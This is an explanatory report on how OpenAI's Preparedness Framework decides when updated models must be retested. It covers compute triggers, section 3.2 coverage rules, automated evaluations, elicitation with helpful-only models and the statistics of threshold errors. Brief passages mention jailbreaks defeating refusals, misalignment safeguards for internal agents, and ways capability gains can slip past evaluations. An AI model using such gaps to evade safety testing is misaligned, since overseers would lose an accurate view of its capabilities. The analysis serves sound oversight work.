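# How OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework Handles Frequent Model Updates

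## OpenAI's rules for retesting models before April 2025

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy under which it tests its AI models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. OpenAI also commits to protective measures before it releases a model with such abilities. It published the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with a second, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), on 15 April 2025.

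Both versions of the framework cover only very large harms. In 2023 OpenAI defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people. In 2025 it specified thousands of people. Other parts of the company's safety work handle lesser problems, such as offensive text or wrong answers. OpenAI presented the 2023 framework partly as a way to meet voluntary commitments it had made that July.

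A test result describes a model as it was when tested. OpenAI keeps changing its models after release, so the framework needs a rule for when the company must test them again.

### How a released model can change

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the main training run, the model learns to predict text by training on a very large dataset, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a usable assistant, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different responses and a reward signal reinforces the ones that work. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at any point during this process.

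Smaller updates to a model are far more common than new main training runs, though less visible. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record several incremental updates to GPT-4o, then the everyday model in ChatGPT, all under the same name. The update of 29 January 2025 moved the end of the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024 and raised its scores on science and mathematics tests. OpenAI could tell users very little about the update of 12 August 2024. It said that the update was "not a new frontier-class model", that people tended to prefer it, and that the company was still working out how to measure and describe such changes in behavior.

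Developers can also derive one model from another. Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, on a stronger model's outputs. Fine-tuning is extra training for a narrow purpose, and customers can do it where OpenAI allows it. Quantization stores a model's internal numbers at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run.

Sometimes OpenAI changes a model's tools or who can access it without changing the model itself. For example, it gave o3-mini a web search tool and let GPT-4o carry out tasks on a schedule. A test of a model without tools may understate what it can do with them. OpenAI can also widen access, for instance by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that anyone can run and alter it.

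### The 2023 retesting rule

In the 2023 framework, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's capacity to act, survive or improve itself without human direction. It planned a set of evaluations for each, including tests on versions fine-tuned for the relevant misuse. OpenAI promised to run these evaluations before, during and after training, "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". That included running them whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

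Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A raw count of operations becomes misleading over time because training methods improve, so later models get more out of the same amount of calculation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes one method as twice as good as another if it reaches the same result with half the compute. Effective compute is the physical compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If a new model uses 1.5 times as many operations as its predecessor and its training methods are 1.4 times as efficient, its effective compute is 2.1 times as high. That is enough to meet OpenAI's trigger, although neither increase would have met it alone.

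Increases in physical compute and improvements in methods compound over several years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, with a factor of 300,000 from physical compute and a factor of 25 from better methods.

The trigger would have applied often. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the physical compute behind notable models grew 4.1 times a year. Multiplied together, these rates mean that effective compute at the frontier doubles about every three and a half months.

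On the web page that accompanied the framework, OpenAI worded the promise slightly differently, saying it would test models at every doubling "during training runs". In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed this and noted that Anthropic had committed to test only at every fourfold increase. He added that drawing out a model's full ability at each doubling, if OpenAI really does it, is neither fast nor cheap.

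However, effective compute is an imprecise measure. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the concept but notes that a given innovation might save a factor of two when training a small model and a factor of ten when training a very large one, so no single multiplier is right for both. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, while Ho and colleagues' rate implies 22,000-fold for the same period. It attributes 88% of its own estimate (on a logarithmic scale) to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. The disagreement would be much smaller over a single model generation, but even a small discrepancy could matter when the threshold is only a doubling. OpenAI did not define effective compute in the 2023 framework or specify the baseline for the doubling, so its staff had to decide both.

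### The Scorecard and the monthly report

OpenAI planned to record the results on a Scorecard, which it described as "dynamic (i.e., frequently updated)". It would rate each of the four risks low, medium, high or critical. In cybersecurity, a low-risk model helps attackers only with routine tasks such as translation. A medium-risk model makes skilled operators much faster at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time they need. A high-risk model can develop valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help. A critical-risk model can do so across all software, or can plan and carry out novel attacks given only a stated goal.

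OpenAI would score each risk twice, running the same evaluations on the model with and without safeguards such as trained refusals. The score without safeguards, called the pre-mitigation score, determined how tightly OpenAI had to secure the model against theft. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below.

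OpenAI published the Scorecard as ratings in system cards, the documents that describe a release's safety testing. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) rated o1 medium for persuasion and CBRN, and low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. OpenAI kept the post-mitigation ratings the same as the pre-mitigation ones, and said it did so out of caution.

The Preparedness team, which ran the evaluations, was to write a monthly report for the Safety Advisory Group (an internal advisory body), OpenAI's leadership and the board of directors. The report would cover changes to the Scorecard, evidence of misuse, forecasts of coming risks and any protective steps the team proposed. The group's chair, the leadership or the board could change how often the report was written.

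OpenAI illustrated the process with two invented scenarios. In one, the team discovers a much more effective way of prompting a model. New projections put cybersecurity risk at critical within six months, once the next model finishes training, and the team asks for a fast-track decision. So the drafters of the 2023 framework knew that measured ability can jump for reasons unrelated to compute. The framework included a general promise to catch any non-trivial change, as well as the fast track, but its only numerical trigger was based on compute.

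### Reasoning models and a faster pace of release

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train them to write out a long chain of thought before answering, trying different strategies and catching mistakes. More of this training can make such a model more capable without changing the base model it starts from. The model can also perform better by reasoning for longer when someone uses it, which takes more compute during use but no additional training.

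The usual estimates of effective compute don't capture either gain well. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text after pre-training. They explicitly excluded chain-of-thought prompting and better fine-tuning, though they noted that these can greatly improve a pre-trained model. OpenAI may have used a broader measure internally, but it never published one.

Two OpenAI releases four weeks apart show that a larger model could score lower on the abilities the company tracked. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small and fast reasoning model, on 31 January 2025. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025), it was the first OpenAI model to reach medium risk for model autonomy, because of its better coding and research engineering. GPT-4.5, released on 27 February, was OpenAI's largest language model. It had more than ten times the computational efficiency of GPT-4, which puts it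 more than three doublings of effective compute beyond GPT-4 if OpenAI spent at least as much physical compute. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) rated it low for autonomy and placed it below o1, o3-mini and the web-research agent deep research on most Preparedness evaluations. METR, an outside evaluator, also found that it performed between GPT-4o and o1 on autonomy and AI research tasks. A rule based only on effective compute would have required testing GPT-4.5 several times and might not have required testing o3-mini.

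OpenAI gave no training-compute figure for o3-mini, so the model may or may not have reached the compute threshold for a retest. OpenAI did run Preparedness evaluations on all of these reasoning models, and their arrival could fairly be called a major algorithmic breakthrough, the other named occasion for a retest. But after that one-time breakthrough, OpenAI could keep improving reasoning models in smaller steps, each below any obvious threshold. The 2023 rule covered those steps only through its general promise to test as often as needed.

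There were soon many steps to watch. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's release notes, with o1's from its system card and those for image generation and GPT-4.1 from ScriptByAI's *Timeline of ChatGPT*:

- 12 September 2024: o1-preview and o1-mini
- 20 November 2024: update to GPT-4o
- 5 December 2024: o1
- 29 January 2025: update to GPT-4o
- 31 January 2025: o3-mini
- 27 February 2025: GPT-4.5
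- 25 March 2025: image generation in GPT-4o
- 27 March 2025: update to GPT-4o
- 14 April 2025: GPT-4.1
- 16 April 2025: o3 and o4-mini

Seven of the ten dates fall in the eleven weeks starting 29 January. A monthly report would often have covered two or three releases, some of them already available to users. The release notes give no Preparedness result for any of the three GPT-4o updates, although OpenAI advertised the January one as better at science and the March one as better at solving hard technical problems.

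The tests that needed people were the slowest. For o1, OpenAI had 46 biology experts compare the model's answers with those of human specialists, and six more worked with the model over a week. Repeating that every few weeks would be hard, and OpenAI did not always repeat it. It ran the Preparedness evaluations for o1 on a near-final checkpoint and judged that the results still applied to the released version, because only post-training had changed and the gains were in following formats and instructions. For o3-mini, it carried over only the red-teaming (attempts by testers to provoke harmful output) and two persuasion tests on human subjects, and ran everything else on the final model.

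Mowshowitz objected to this in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, calling it unacceptable for a model that pushed the frontier as far as o1 did. The o1 card gives his complaint some support. The tested version of o1 solved 13% of professional-level hacking challenges, compared with 16% for the older o1-preview, and 13% of college-level challenges, compared with 25%. OpenAI attributed most of the gap to o1-preview's better instruction-following, and instruction-following was one of the things OpenAI improved in o1 before release. The released model may therefore have been somewhat better at hacking than its card indicated. Its rating would probably have been the same, since o1-preview was also rated low despite its higher scores. Still, a change that seems minor can alter the results OpenAI was carrying over.

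In February 2025, OpenAI said in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* that it would release a revised framework. The update mentioned refinements to risk thresholds and mitigation strategies but not the pace of releases. By April, that pace was one of four stated reasons for the revision, along with the planning needed for stronger models' safeguards, the growing number of frontier developers and the experience of the past year. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it could now release better models more often than ever because advances in reasoning "unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), added that improvements came "sometimes without major new training runs". To keep up, OpenAI decided to rely on automated evaluations, with slower expert studies to check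 them. It released o3 and o4-mini the day after the announcement, and OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first to apply the new rules.

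## Which updates the 2025 framework covers

Section 3.2 of the 2025 framework, "Testing scope", sets out which releases OpenAI must assess. OpenAI removed the 2023 trigger, a doubling of effective compute, and did not replace it with another number. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was changing the framework again, but section 3.2 governed its releases for the sixteen months before that.

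Coverage depends on two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI defined them separately for each of three Tracked Categories, the areas it measures for severe risk. In shortened form, a model reaches a threshold if it does the following:

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human help |
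| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career research engineer for each of them would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown for example by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

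OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model rated High. It must also have them during development if the model is rated Critical. OpenAI no longer rates models below High.

An internal Capabilities Report gives a model's evaluation results. An internal Safeguards Report lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each with protective measures and gives evidence that those measures work.

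### The general test

The framework applies to any new or updated deployment if it has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks that come with that threshold.

OpenAI wrote the test for deployments, so it can apply when the model stays the same and only its tools or users change. Staff have to apply the test before they have any results, because they use it to decide whether to run the evaluations. OpenAI gave no probability for "plausible", so one employee might think a 2% chance of crossing a threshold is enough and another might want 20%. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides ambiguous cases.

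The condition about Safeguards Reports lets OpenAI reuse earlier work. For example, if OpenAI has shown in a report that its refusals and monitoring are adequate for a model that can help novices create known biological threats, it can rely on that report for a new version with the same ability and protections. But the report would not be enough if the new version might also reach High for cybersecurity. OpenAI expected that most deployments would need few new safeguards.

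### OpenAI's four examples

The clearest of the four examples covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, such as o1 or o3. OpenAI does not have to estimate these models' chance of reaching a threshold, because it listed them all. However, it did not define "frontier", and it had released GPT-4.1 the day before it published the framework.

The list also includes agentic systems, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, if they represent a "substantial increase in the capability frontier". OpenAI explicitly included significant agents that it deploys only internally. The otherwise critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this wide scope good. OpenAI did not specify whether the frontier means its own best systems or the whole industry's. If OpenAI fell behind a rival, a new agent could be a large step for the company without advancing the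 industry's frontier.

An existing model comes under the framework again if OpenAI significantly changes the conditions of its deployment and the change makes either report "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. OpenAI has this rule because it tries to test what an attacker could do with the access it offers. If it plans to release a model's weights, for instance, it should fine-tune the model as part of the test. Results for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers may not hold once anyone can retrain it.

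Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concluded that an assessment can clear a model only under a fixed set of conditions. OpenAI should therefore state those conditions with each result, for example that customers cannot fine-tune the model and that certain safeguards are running. If a condition no longer holds, OpenAI has to evaluate the model again.

Existing models can also become more capable than they were in testing without any action by OpenAI, for example if someone publishes a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools. Partly for this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Elsewhere in the framework, it promised to follow such advances and reassess its evaluations "as needed". The coverage test would not prompt a reassessment, because OpenAI would have deployed nothing new.

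The remaining example is incremental updates and distilled models "with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Taken literally, this excludes updates whose large gains OpenAI had planned. That probably makes little practical difference, since a planned gain big enough to matter could plausibly reach a threshold and so meet the general test.

### Footnote 6

OpenAI added a footnote about models that it distills, fine-tunes or quantizes from a parent model that did not cross a High threshold. These models will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures, "barring reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred".

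This makes good sense for quantization, which usually doesn't make a model more capable, and for most distillation into smaller models. The case is weaker for fine-tuning, because OpenAI had been making its models more capable through further training after the main run.

The footnote applies only to parent models below High. For a distilled version of a High model, OpenAI has to go back to the general test, where safeguards matter as well as capability. One safeguard OpenAI suggests is training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a smaller copy may refuse less reliably than its parent. The parent's Safeguards Report would then not be valid for the copy, even if the copy is less capable overall. Monitoring that runs outside the model would carry over more easily.

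OpenAI will also select "an appropriate checkpoint" to assess before release if its forecasts and threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm) indicate a potential severe risk during development. One checkpoint would be enough to meet this commitment, which applies only if OpenAI has made such a forecast.

### A decision procedure and four cases

OpenAI did not write section 3.2 as a series of steps, but it can work as one:

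1. Check whether OpenAI is deploying something new or changed, inside or outside the company. If not, the section does not apply.
2. If it is a frontier model for external release, or an agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, assess it.
3. If OpenAI is significantly changing the access to an existing model or its features, check whether both existing reports still reasonably apply. If either does not, assess the deployment.
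4. If the model itself has changed, find the lowest threshold in each Tracked Category whose risks no valid Safeguards Report addresses. Assess the update if it has a plausible chance of reaching any of these thresholds.
5. In applying step 4 to a distilled, fine-tuned or quantized version of a model below High, presume that no assessment is needed unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.
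6. If the answer is still unclear, ask the SAG.

A small update to a model that is below High in every category, like the GPT-4o updates of early 2025, is not a new frontier model and doesn't change users' access. OpenAI can therefore release it without any Preparedness evaluation unless the company has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

However, the general test and the footnote can conflict for such an update. If the parent was just below a High threshold, even a small gain has a plausible chance of pushing the new version over it. The update then meets the general test even though its capability has not increased significantly, and an employee who relied on the footnote alone would release it untested. The general test should prevail, because the footnote describes only what is ordinarily necessary.

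OpenAI should already have a Safeguards Report for a model at High for biology, so the High threshold for biology no longer brings updates to that model under the framework. A refresh of the model may fall outside the framework unless it could reach Critical, could reach High in another category that has no report, or makes an existing report invalid. Critical became a practical concern for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a model had reached it for the first time.

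The High level covers a wide range of capability. It could include both a model that gives novices some meaningful help with a known biological threat and one that makes their success likely. An update that moved a model from the first to the second arguably ought to get a new assessment. The SAG considers the level of capability in the Capabilities Report when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, so a much more capable model undermines its earlier judgment. OpenAI's example of unexpectedly significant increases also has no exception for High models. But both arguments apply only if somebody finds that the gain was large. If the gain is modest, OpenAI can reasonably reply that the same refusals and monitoring already protect against the same harm.

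OpenAI names customer fine-tuning as an example of a change in deployment conditions, but enabling it requires a new assessment only if one of the two reports also stops being applicable. For a model below High, the main danger is that customers will teach it to do something it could not do before. The loss of its refusals matters less, since OpenAI already aims to run its capability tests on a version that almost never refuses. For a High model, the loss of refusals may be the main danger, because the Safeguards Report may depend on them. OpenAI could reduce the need for a new assessment by testing a fine-tuned version from the start. It could also offer fine-tuning only to customers it trusts, a safeguard it suggests in an appendix.

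The framework covers an agent that OpenAI uses only internally if the agent is significant and substantially advances the frontier. If the agent is High for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful actions that the model takes on its own, for large-scale internal deployment. If it is High only for self-improvement, the threshold table requires only security controls, although a lab would especially want to use an agent internally if it speeds up AI research. OpenAI could also improve an internal agent every few weeks without any single version being a substantial advance on the previous one.

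### How OpenAI would notice a gain

For most incremental updates, OpenAI has to run an assessment only if the gain in capability is large. This is circular, because the best way to measure the gain is to test the update.

Some evidence about an update's abilities is available without a Preparedness evaluation. Developers routinely run general benchmarks, as OpenAI did for its January 2025 update to GPT-4o. Changes in training are also evidence, since a new reinforcement learning method or a large set of expert biology data gives more reason to suspect new abilities than a change of tone does. Users may discover new abilities too, but only after the model is public.

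None of this measures dangerous capabilities directly, and a guess can easily be wrong. For example, a guess based on the sizes of GPT-4.5 and o3-mini would have been wrong.

The simplest solution would be to run the automated evaluations on every update. OpenAI chose these evaluations because they suit frequent releases, so doing so should be manageable. OpenAI could do this under the framework, but section 3.2 does not require it.

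An invented example shows what could otherwise go wrong. A model scored 50 at its last full evaluation, and each update adds 3 points. The indicative threshold, the automated test score indicating that the model may have reached High, is 60.

| Version | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain since last full evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last full evaluation | 50 | – | – |
| First update | 53 | 3 | 3 |
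| Second update | 56 | 3 | 6 |
| Third update | 59 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth update | 62 | 3 | 12 |

The fourth update crosses the threshold, although none of the four looked large. Anyone who compares each version only with the previous one will see the same modest gain every time and eventually come to expect it. Measurement error adds to the problem. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.8, so testers could not reliably distinguish a 3-point gain from no gain. They could easily detect the 12-point gain since the last full evaluation.

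OpenAI's general test gives the right result here if staff apply it to the total. A model at 59 clearly has a plausible chance of reaching 60 with its next update, and one at 56 arguably does too. But OpenAI did not specify the baseline for measuring a "significant increase", and staff would not know that the model had reached 59 without testing it.

One remedy is a safety buffer, a margin below the threshold that allows for gains between evaluations. With a 6-point buffer, OpenAI could release two such updates untested only if the model had last scored below 54. The model at 50 qualifies, but after two updates it scores 56, so OpenAI would then have to test every further update or prepare safeguards.

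*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the lack of any such buffer, mainly because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. It also notes that OpenAI hardly mentions forecasting capabilities, which had a larger role in the 2023 framework. OpenAI did promise to take the uncertainty of its tests into account, and it may set its indicative thresholds low enough to leave a margin, though it did not commit to one.

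### Judgment or fixed numbers

One good reason not to rely on a fixed trigger is that it can measure the wrong thing, as effective compute did once reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with the company's legal duties, describes the Preparedness Framework as not depending on specific legal compute thresholds.

A fixed schedule can also make testing worse. The AI developer Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after three months of accumulated post-training improvements, but extended the interval to six months in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. OpenAI could have had the same problem on a larger scale, because its pace of release in early 2025 would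 have left an average of eleven days for each assessment.

Experts can also consider why a score rose. A 3-point gain on a biology test might come from better recall of textbook facts or from a new ability to troubleshoot laboratory work, and the new ability would be much more worrying.

The main disadvantage of judgment is that it is hard to check. Under the 2023 rule, an employee who knew that effective compute had doubled without new tests could have pointed to a broken promise. It is much harder to prove that an untested update had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and the people who make that decision work for a company that wants to release the update. OpenAI could keep most of the benefits of judgment and still set a limit, for example by requiring a new evaluation after a certain number of updates or months while leaving staff free to test sooner.

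The latest policies of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both come closer to such a limit. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if Google believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Google checks for material changes in capability at the end of post-training runs and compares the new checkpoint with the last one that had a full assessment, so in the invented example it would see a gain of 12 points at the fourth update. Anthropic relies more on a regular schedule. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results for all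 its publicly deployed models, so small gains could build up for roughly half a year before it had to analyze them. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analyzed in public. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish such an analysis. Neither company defines a "material" or "significant" gain in numbers.

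## Automated evaluations as the routine test

OpenAI runs its full set of scalable evaluations on a covered model before deploying it. These are automated tests, such as a bank of questions that a program can grade. If the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) wants more evidence after seeing the results, it can ask for a deep dive, a slower investigation that usually needs human experts.

### From score to decision

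A scalable evaluation measures a proxy, an ability that is easier to test than the one OpenAI is worried about. For example, OpenAI can ask a model to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol and treat a good score as a sign that the model might help a beginner make a biological weapon, which OpenAI can't test by having a beginner try.

For each scalable evaluation, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that suggests a model may have reached High or Critical. Setting it early makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. OpenAI did not publish these scores in the framework or specify the tests. Mowshowitz complained that this makes it very difficult to know how much to trust the process, though he accepted that the tests will have to change over time.

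OpenAI's staff put the scores in the Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. Crossing an indicative threshold is not conclusive, because the SAG also considers other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. It can decide that the model has reached the capability threshold and recommend safeguards, or ask for a deep dive. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can conclude that the model does not have High capability and recommend no further action.

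OpenAI lists expert red-teaming, consultations, laboratory experiments and tests by outside evaluators as deep dives. It wants them to settle doubtful cases and to check that the automated tests measure the right things. It calls these checks "periodic" but sets no schedule. The SAG has much more reason to order a deep dive when scores are high or hard to interpret than when they are low. So falsely low scores from an automated test make an investigation less likely.

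### What a proxy can show

*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the tests OpenAI ran on o1-preview, examines whether each test is clearly easier than helping a novice. This is the right question to ask about a low score, because a model that can't find an obvious error in a published protocol probably can't guide a novice through a whole project. But a model can fail a test that is harder than the dangerous task and still be useful to a novice.

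One of OpenAI's tests covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. OpenAI designed the questions to be obscure to anyone outside the field, and some answers require tracking down a paper's authors. A beginner might need much less knowledge than the test demands. According to the critique, this test is harder than the one on published protocols, but it is unclear how much harder because OpenAI and its partner Gryphon Scientific shared no example questions.

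A score is also hard to interpret without a human comparison. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas, so a model that scored 25% on those questions would do better than the average specialist.

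High scores are also ambiguous, because a model may answer hard questions correctly but be of little use to someone who lacks hands-on laboratory skill or can't recognize a failed experiment. To find out whether the model helps, researchers would have to watch people use it in a laboratory, which is why OpenAI included laboratory studies among its deep dives.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

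OpenAI aims to measure what a determined attacker could get out of the model, which may be far more than an ordinary user sees. It therefore tests at the highest-capability settings with the best scaffolds available at the time. It also tests a version that almost never refuses questions in the Tracked Categories, often called a "helpful-only" model. Refusals would count as wrong answers and make the model look less able than it is, and an attacker might get past them with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat refusals.

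Results also depend on the number of attempts. In its hacking tests, OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 tries. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try would be counted as solving the challenge about 72% of the time. This seems a fair way to count, since a real attacker can usually try again.

When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them as an attacker might, to see whether they could reach High capability. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes this work as resource-intensive, so outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's methods and results instead of repeating the work themselves. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse, but it no longer promises this for models that stay on its own servers.

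Even with all this effort, a result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. If the model fails a task, the testers know only that they couldn't get it to succeed with the tools and time they had.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows that a test's result can depend heavily on how much help the model gets. OpenAI asked several models to break into a simulated online retailer's network and steal data. None could do it unaided or with a rough plan. When OpenAI gave them part of the code for the solution, o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent all succeeded with high accuracy. An attacker with some skill could supply part of that help.

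Treating a score as a lower bound on a model's ability assumes that the test is valid. A model that can browse the web may look up the answer to a question meant to test its reasoning, which makes its score too high. OpenAI calls this contamination and, where it matters, compares models without browsing. But finding information online is also one way an agent can help an attacker, so removing the browser can hide a real ability.

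### The ChatGPT agent determination

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined the research abilities of deep research with Operator's ability to use a web browser, and it could also run code. OpenAI treated it as High for biological and chemical capability, though it admitted it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

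OpenAI based the decision on seven biological evaluations. Four are sets of questions, and the other three relied on human experts:

| Evaluation | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Answer questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | Above 20% at every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting | Answer 350 unpublished questions about laboratory experiments, using text and images | No higher than earlier models, but above the average human score of 40% |
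| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Fix serious errors in common protocols (108 questions) | Best of the models compared, but below the median expert score of 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions that require practical experience | Above the 80th-percentile expert score of 63%, but below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Probing by Signature Science | Help experts design new threats | No session rated Critical |
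| SecureBio assessment | Answer hard questions, carry out agentic tasks and respond to red-teaming | About as good as o3, but better when it had to combine many sources |
| Expert deep dives | Help seven experts with risky tasks for three to five hours each | Average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10 |

OpenAI gave these human scores for comparison but didn't say which, if any, served as indicative thresholds. The results were mixed. The model beat most experts on tacit knowledge but not on fixing protocols, and its virology score was no better than its predecessors'.

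The experts found differences that mostly did not show up in the question sets. SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. It did no better than o3 on fifteen hard virology questions. SecureBio concluded that ChatGPT agent's main advantage was its ability to find and combine information, and that this would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

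Partway through SecureBio's testing, the agent apparently changed and began answering after a single short step of reasoning instead of long chains of searches and calculations. Its scores on two sets of questions then fell below o3's, so anyone who had seen only those scores would have underestimated the model.

The seven experts in OpenAI's deep dives rated the model's knowledge as roughly equal to a specialist's. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment, and some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The High threshold concerns people with only basic technical training, so these findings did not show that the model had reached it.

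OpenAI chose High for ChatGPT agent because earlier OpenAI models had already been "on the cusp" of the threshold and ChatGPT agent was somewhat better. OpenAI reasoned that recent gains might each look minor but could together carry a model across the threshold. This avoids the mistake of judging each update only against the last one, although nothing in section 3.2 or 3.3 of the framework contains an instruction to add up gains in this way.

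*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as precautionary and called OpenAI's approach a model for other developers. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, also thought the designation was right, but asked why it had not come sooner. In *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, he pointed out that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their specialties. OpenAI had nevertheless concluded in April that o3 was below High, and according to Stein-Perlman it never explained why o3 would not give novices meaningful help.

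*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* points out that OpenAI had said its models were on the cusp of High without explaining how it reached that conclusion or what results would have changed its mind. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave a reason for caution but still didn't specify a score that would have settled whether the model was High, so it's hard to predict from this case how OpenAI would treat another model with slightly lower scores.

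### Chance errors near a threshold

Even a perfectly designed test can give the wrong result by chance when a model's ability is close to the threshold. Suppose a test has 100 questions and an indicative threshold of 60%, and a model would average 62% over many such tests. The model's true ability is above the threshold, but its score on any one test has a standard error of about 4.9 points, so it will score below 60% about 30% of the time.

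Adding questions helps, but slowly. The same model would still fall below the line about 19% of the time with 400 questions and about 9% of the time with 1,000.

OpenAI could instead lower the test's threshold to 54%. The original 100-question test would then miss this model only about 4% of the time, but it would also flag a weaker model, with a true rate of 50%, about 24% of the time, compared with 3% at the old threshold. OpenAI says in the framework that it wants tests with high recall, meaning they catch most models that have reached a capability threshold, and high precision, meaning most models they flag have reached it. A short test can't have both high recall and high precision for models near the capability threshold.

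ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score near 42% has a standard error of almost 5 points, and the test can't reliably distinguish a model slightly below the median expert from one slightly above. Changes to the test can affect scores as much as chance does. OpenAI originally reported 43% for a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing, just above the median expert. After OpenAI filtered out contaminated results more thoroughly, the same model scored below the median.

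OpenAI publishes 95% confidence intervals but warns that they may be too narrow for small tests. It calculates them by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, which measures how much the score would vary if the model took the same test again. This method doesn't fully measure how much the score depends on the choice of problems. If a model always solved the same 59 questions on a 100-question test and always failed the other 41, the interval around its 59% score would have no width, yet a different set of 100 questions on the same subject might give 65%.

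Running several tests reduces the role of chance. If a model had an independent 30% chance of falling below the line on each of four tests, it would fall below all four less than 1% of the time. But this doesn't protect against poor elicitation, because a bad scaffold or a hidden tendency to refuse could lower all four scores together. Adding more questions would only make the wrong result look more certain.

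### Testing in days

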